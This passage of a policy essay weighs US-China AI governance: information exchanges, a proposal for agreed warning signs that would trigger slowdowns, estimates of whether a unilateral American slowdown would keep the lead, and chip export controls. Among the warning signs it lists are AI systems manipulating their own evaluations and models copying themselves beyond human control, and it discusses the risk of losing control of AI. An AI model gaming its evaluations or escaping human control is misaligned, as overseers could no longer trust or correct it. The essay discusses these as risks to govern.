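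Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. Under the Vienna Document, European states, Russia and the United States exchange information about their armed forces. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop. War on the Rocks notes that such departures can provide early warning because they break a pattern that others expect, but Russia's announcement came a year after it invaded Ukraine, too late to warn of the invasion.

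Researchers disagree about where the two governments should begin. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, considers military AI the most tractable subject because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a research institute in Beijing, proposes starting with the risk that criminals and terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Such misuse is probably the easier subject, since neither government has to reveal anything about its own weapons, but military AI matters more if one of the two is revisionist.

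Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular technical exchanges that don't require either side to trade concessions. Limits on AI might follow once trust had recovered. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* goes further and advises Washington to talk to China but sign nothing. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty, arguing that by the time Japan withdrew, the other signatories had spent years designing their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. This is partly true, but the United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, so a reluctant Congress probably held its navy back more than the limits did.

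### Agreeing on when to brake

Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a step between exchanging information and pausing. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. Under her proposal, governments would agree in advance on warning signs and on specific work that developers must slow or stop when those signs appear. They would not try to negotiate how fast AI should develop.

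Her possible warning signs include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does without human help
- more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their own evaluations
- a sharp rise in dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- development methods that leave people less able to see what an AI system is doing

The brakes would take effect before a model could do something catastrophic, such as copying itself beyond human control. Wagman thinks the two countries need to agree only that neither would benefit from a catastrophe. She doesn't expect them to agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. Since perfect verification is impossible, she wants cheating to be detectable and to carry consequences serious enough that both states find it rational to comply.

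The warning signs would have to allow for the delay between reports. Suppose the two states want AI to do no more than half of AI research without human help, the share is doubling every three months, and they exchange figures once a quarter. A state that truthfully reported 49% could reach 98% before its next report. To keep the share below 50%, the states would have to start slowing down at about 25%.

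Another problem is deciding which country has to stop. If each country stops when its own models show the warning signs, the leader will usually stop first while the follower catches up, which American officials who value the lead would dislike. If both countries stop as soon as either country's models show the signs, China has to accept second place, which it has objected to before. The proposal postpones this argument until the signs appear, when both governments may be more frightened and so more willing to compromise. But by then, one country may also suddenly be well ahead.

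Wagman's plan requires less trust than a promise of good conduct, but once the brakes are applied, they amount to a pause. Each government would then need the same methods for finding chips and checking workloads as in any other pause. A revisionist could agree to the warning signs today, collect information about its rival, and dispute the evidence when it was time to stop.

Wagman's former field also shows how hard it is to penalize a powerful state for cheating. The Financial Action Task Force, where she chaired a risk group, blacklists countries that fail to act against money laundering, and banks elsewhere then treat those countries' transactions with suspicion. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but its members declined Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia. They would probably find it even harder to punish the United States or China.

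### Slowing down alone

The United States could also slow its developers without waiting for China. A common objection is that China would keep its pace and take the lead. ChinaTalk examined it in December 2026 and concluded that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think.

Its estimate starts with the current gap of six or seven months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. But Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before that. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the measured lead.

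The gap in compute gives an estimate of how far behind China would be if it had no American work to follow. According to IFP, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) lets the Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months.

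ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another. Distillation is one form of it. A developer a few months behind can also copy methods the leader has shown to work, buy the same training data later at a much lower price, or steal the leader's secrets. The author suspects that these together are worth a little more than 6.5 months to China.

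The estimate matters for a slowdown because American progress helps China progress. If American companies advance more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy.

One way to slow down that ChinaTalk considers is for the government to restrict the companies' compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each advance takes a multiple of the compute the last one took, so a company can give up a large share of its compute and lose less ground than one might expect.

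A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth roughly 3.25 months on IFP's figures. The table assumes that only compute matters and that China doesn't slow down for any other reason. It shows the American lead in two cases, one where drafting always cuts the gap by half and one where it always cuts the gap by 6.5 months.

| American compute given up | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting wins back half | Lead if drafting wins back 6.5 months |
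|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 70% | 7.4 months | 3.7 months | 0.9 months |
| 90% | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | None |

The third row is close to the cut in capabilities research in Larsen and Dean's pacing plan. The leading country would stay ahead after such a cut, but its lead might shrink to less than a month, and nobody can measure the gap between the two countries that precisely. The calculation also leaves out AI that speeds up AI research. If such AI soon makes progress much faster, a country that limits its use could fall behind more quickly than calculated here.

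A complete American stop would be riskier than slowing down. Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models and might reach the present frontier within six to nine months. They would then be ahead, although they would no longer have more advanced models to learn from.

The other scenario in ChinaTalk's analysis is a delay in release. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months to test it, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from. The true gap would probably stay the same and might widen. But models would keep improving inside American companies, so the delay would do little to reduce the danger of losing control of them.

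A release delay might also be hard to defend in Washington. If American companies released their models six months later, a seven-month public lead over Chinese models would at first shrink to about one month. Newspapers would report that China had almost caught up, and officials might struggle to explain that American companies had a larger lead in models they hadn't released.

### How reliable the estimates are

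The evidence on drafting is thin. IFP calibrated its estimate partly on distillation experiments that DeepSeek ran with R1, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that other researchers' estimates vary widely.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation. They now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting outputs to train other models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that attackers now get 90% to 99% less data as a result, but it expects them to find ways around these measures. Resellers in China offer access to Anthropic's models through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A model's actions are also harder to hide than its reasoning. When a model writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and can train another model on that record.

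If these defences worked, China would fall further behind, and the United States could slow down for longer without losing its lead. But an American slowdown would then do less to slow China, because China would depend less on American models.

Some estimates of the gap are shorter. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, put it at three to six months, according to Wccftech's *Chinese AI models trail U.S. by just 3 to 6 months*, and argued that heavier American regulation would help China. He was defending a policy, and he offered a judgement rather than a worked estimate. Still, a three-month lead would leave very little room to slow down, because giving up half of American compute would set the US back about 3.25 months.

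ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies will make up for scarce chips with cleverer methods, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too.

Milder rules carry less risk under any of these estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* discusses proposals that companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons. It describes these measures as relatively cheap. They would barely slow anyone down, so they provide little evidence about whether the United States could safely slow its frontier AI development.

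### Racing while denying chips

Opponents of a slowdown, including Dodge and Hochberg, would develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the chips it needs to keep up. According to speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the theory behind the chip controls is that more computing power makes better models, progress may be exponential, and chips are the part of the industry the United States can best control.

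This policy has some advantages over slowing down. It doesn't depend on China's aims. A larger lead also protects the United States if it has underestimated China, and a lead given up for caution may be hard to regain.

The evidence is mixed on whether denial works. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the controls show signs of working and that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Amir points out that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing a phone chip that the controls were supposed to prevent. Making AI chips by the million is much harder, so the example doesn't show that China can close the gap in compute.

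The United States could also deny chips and slow down at the same time, which is roughly what Amodei wants. The compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is about two-fifths of China's total. If the November 2026 rule cut off all of it, and the leading Chinese laboratories lost the same share as other Chinese companies, the American advantage in compute would grow from 16-fold to about 27-fold. By the same rough calculation as before, that would add about 2.4 months to the American lead. The United States could keep the longer lead, or slow down by that much and stay about as far ahead as it is now.

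Racing also helps China more than supporters of racing usually acknowledge. If Chinese companies can close half of the gap by learning from American models, American companies that hurry towards more capable systems also speed up Chinese progress. Chip controls limit this but don't stop it, because a Chinese developer can learn from an American model without owning American chips. The controls also don't make an American company less likely to lose control of its own system.

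Whether to race or slow down therefore depends partly on which danger is more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing carries a 15% chance of losing control of American AI and a 5% chance of Chinese domination, and that slowing down would change these to 9% and 8%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, slowing down is better, because it lowers the total risk from 20% to 17%. But if slowing down lowered the chance of losing control only to 13%, the total would rise to 21%, and racing would be better. So a government could accept ChinaTalk's estimates and still prefer to race.

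A slowdown within the American lead would do little to reassure Beijing, because an aggressive state could do the same and keep its advantage. Its merit is that it would work for a time even if China were revisionist and had no intention of slowing down. Once Chinese developers could build dangerous systems without American models to follow, slower American development would no longer reduce the danger from Chinese AI, and Washington would need Beijing's cooperation or some way to force Beijing to stop.
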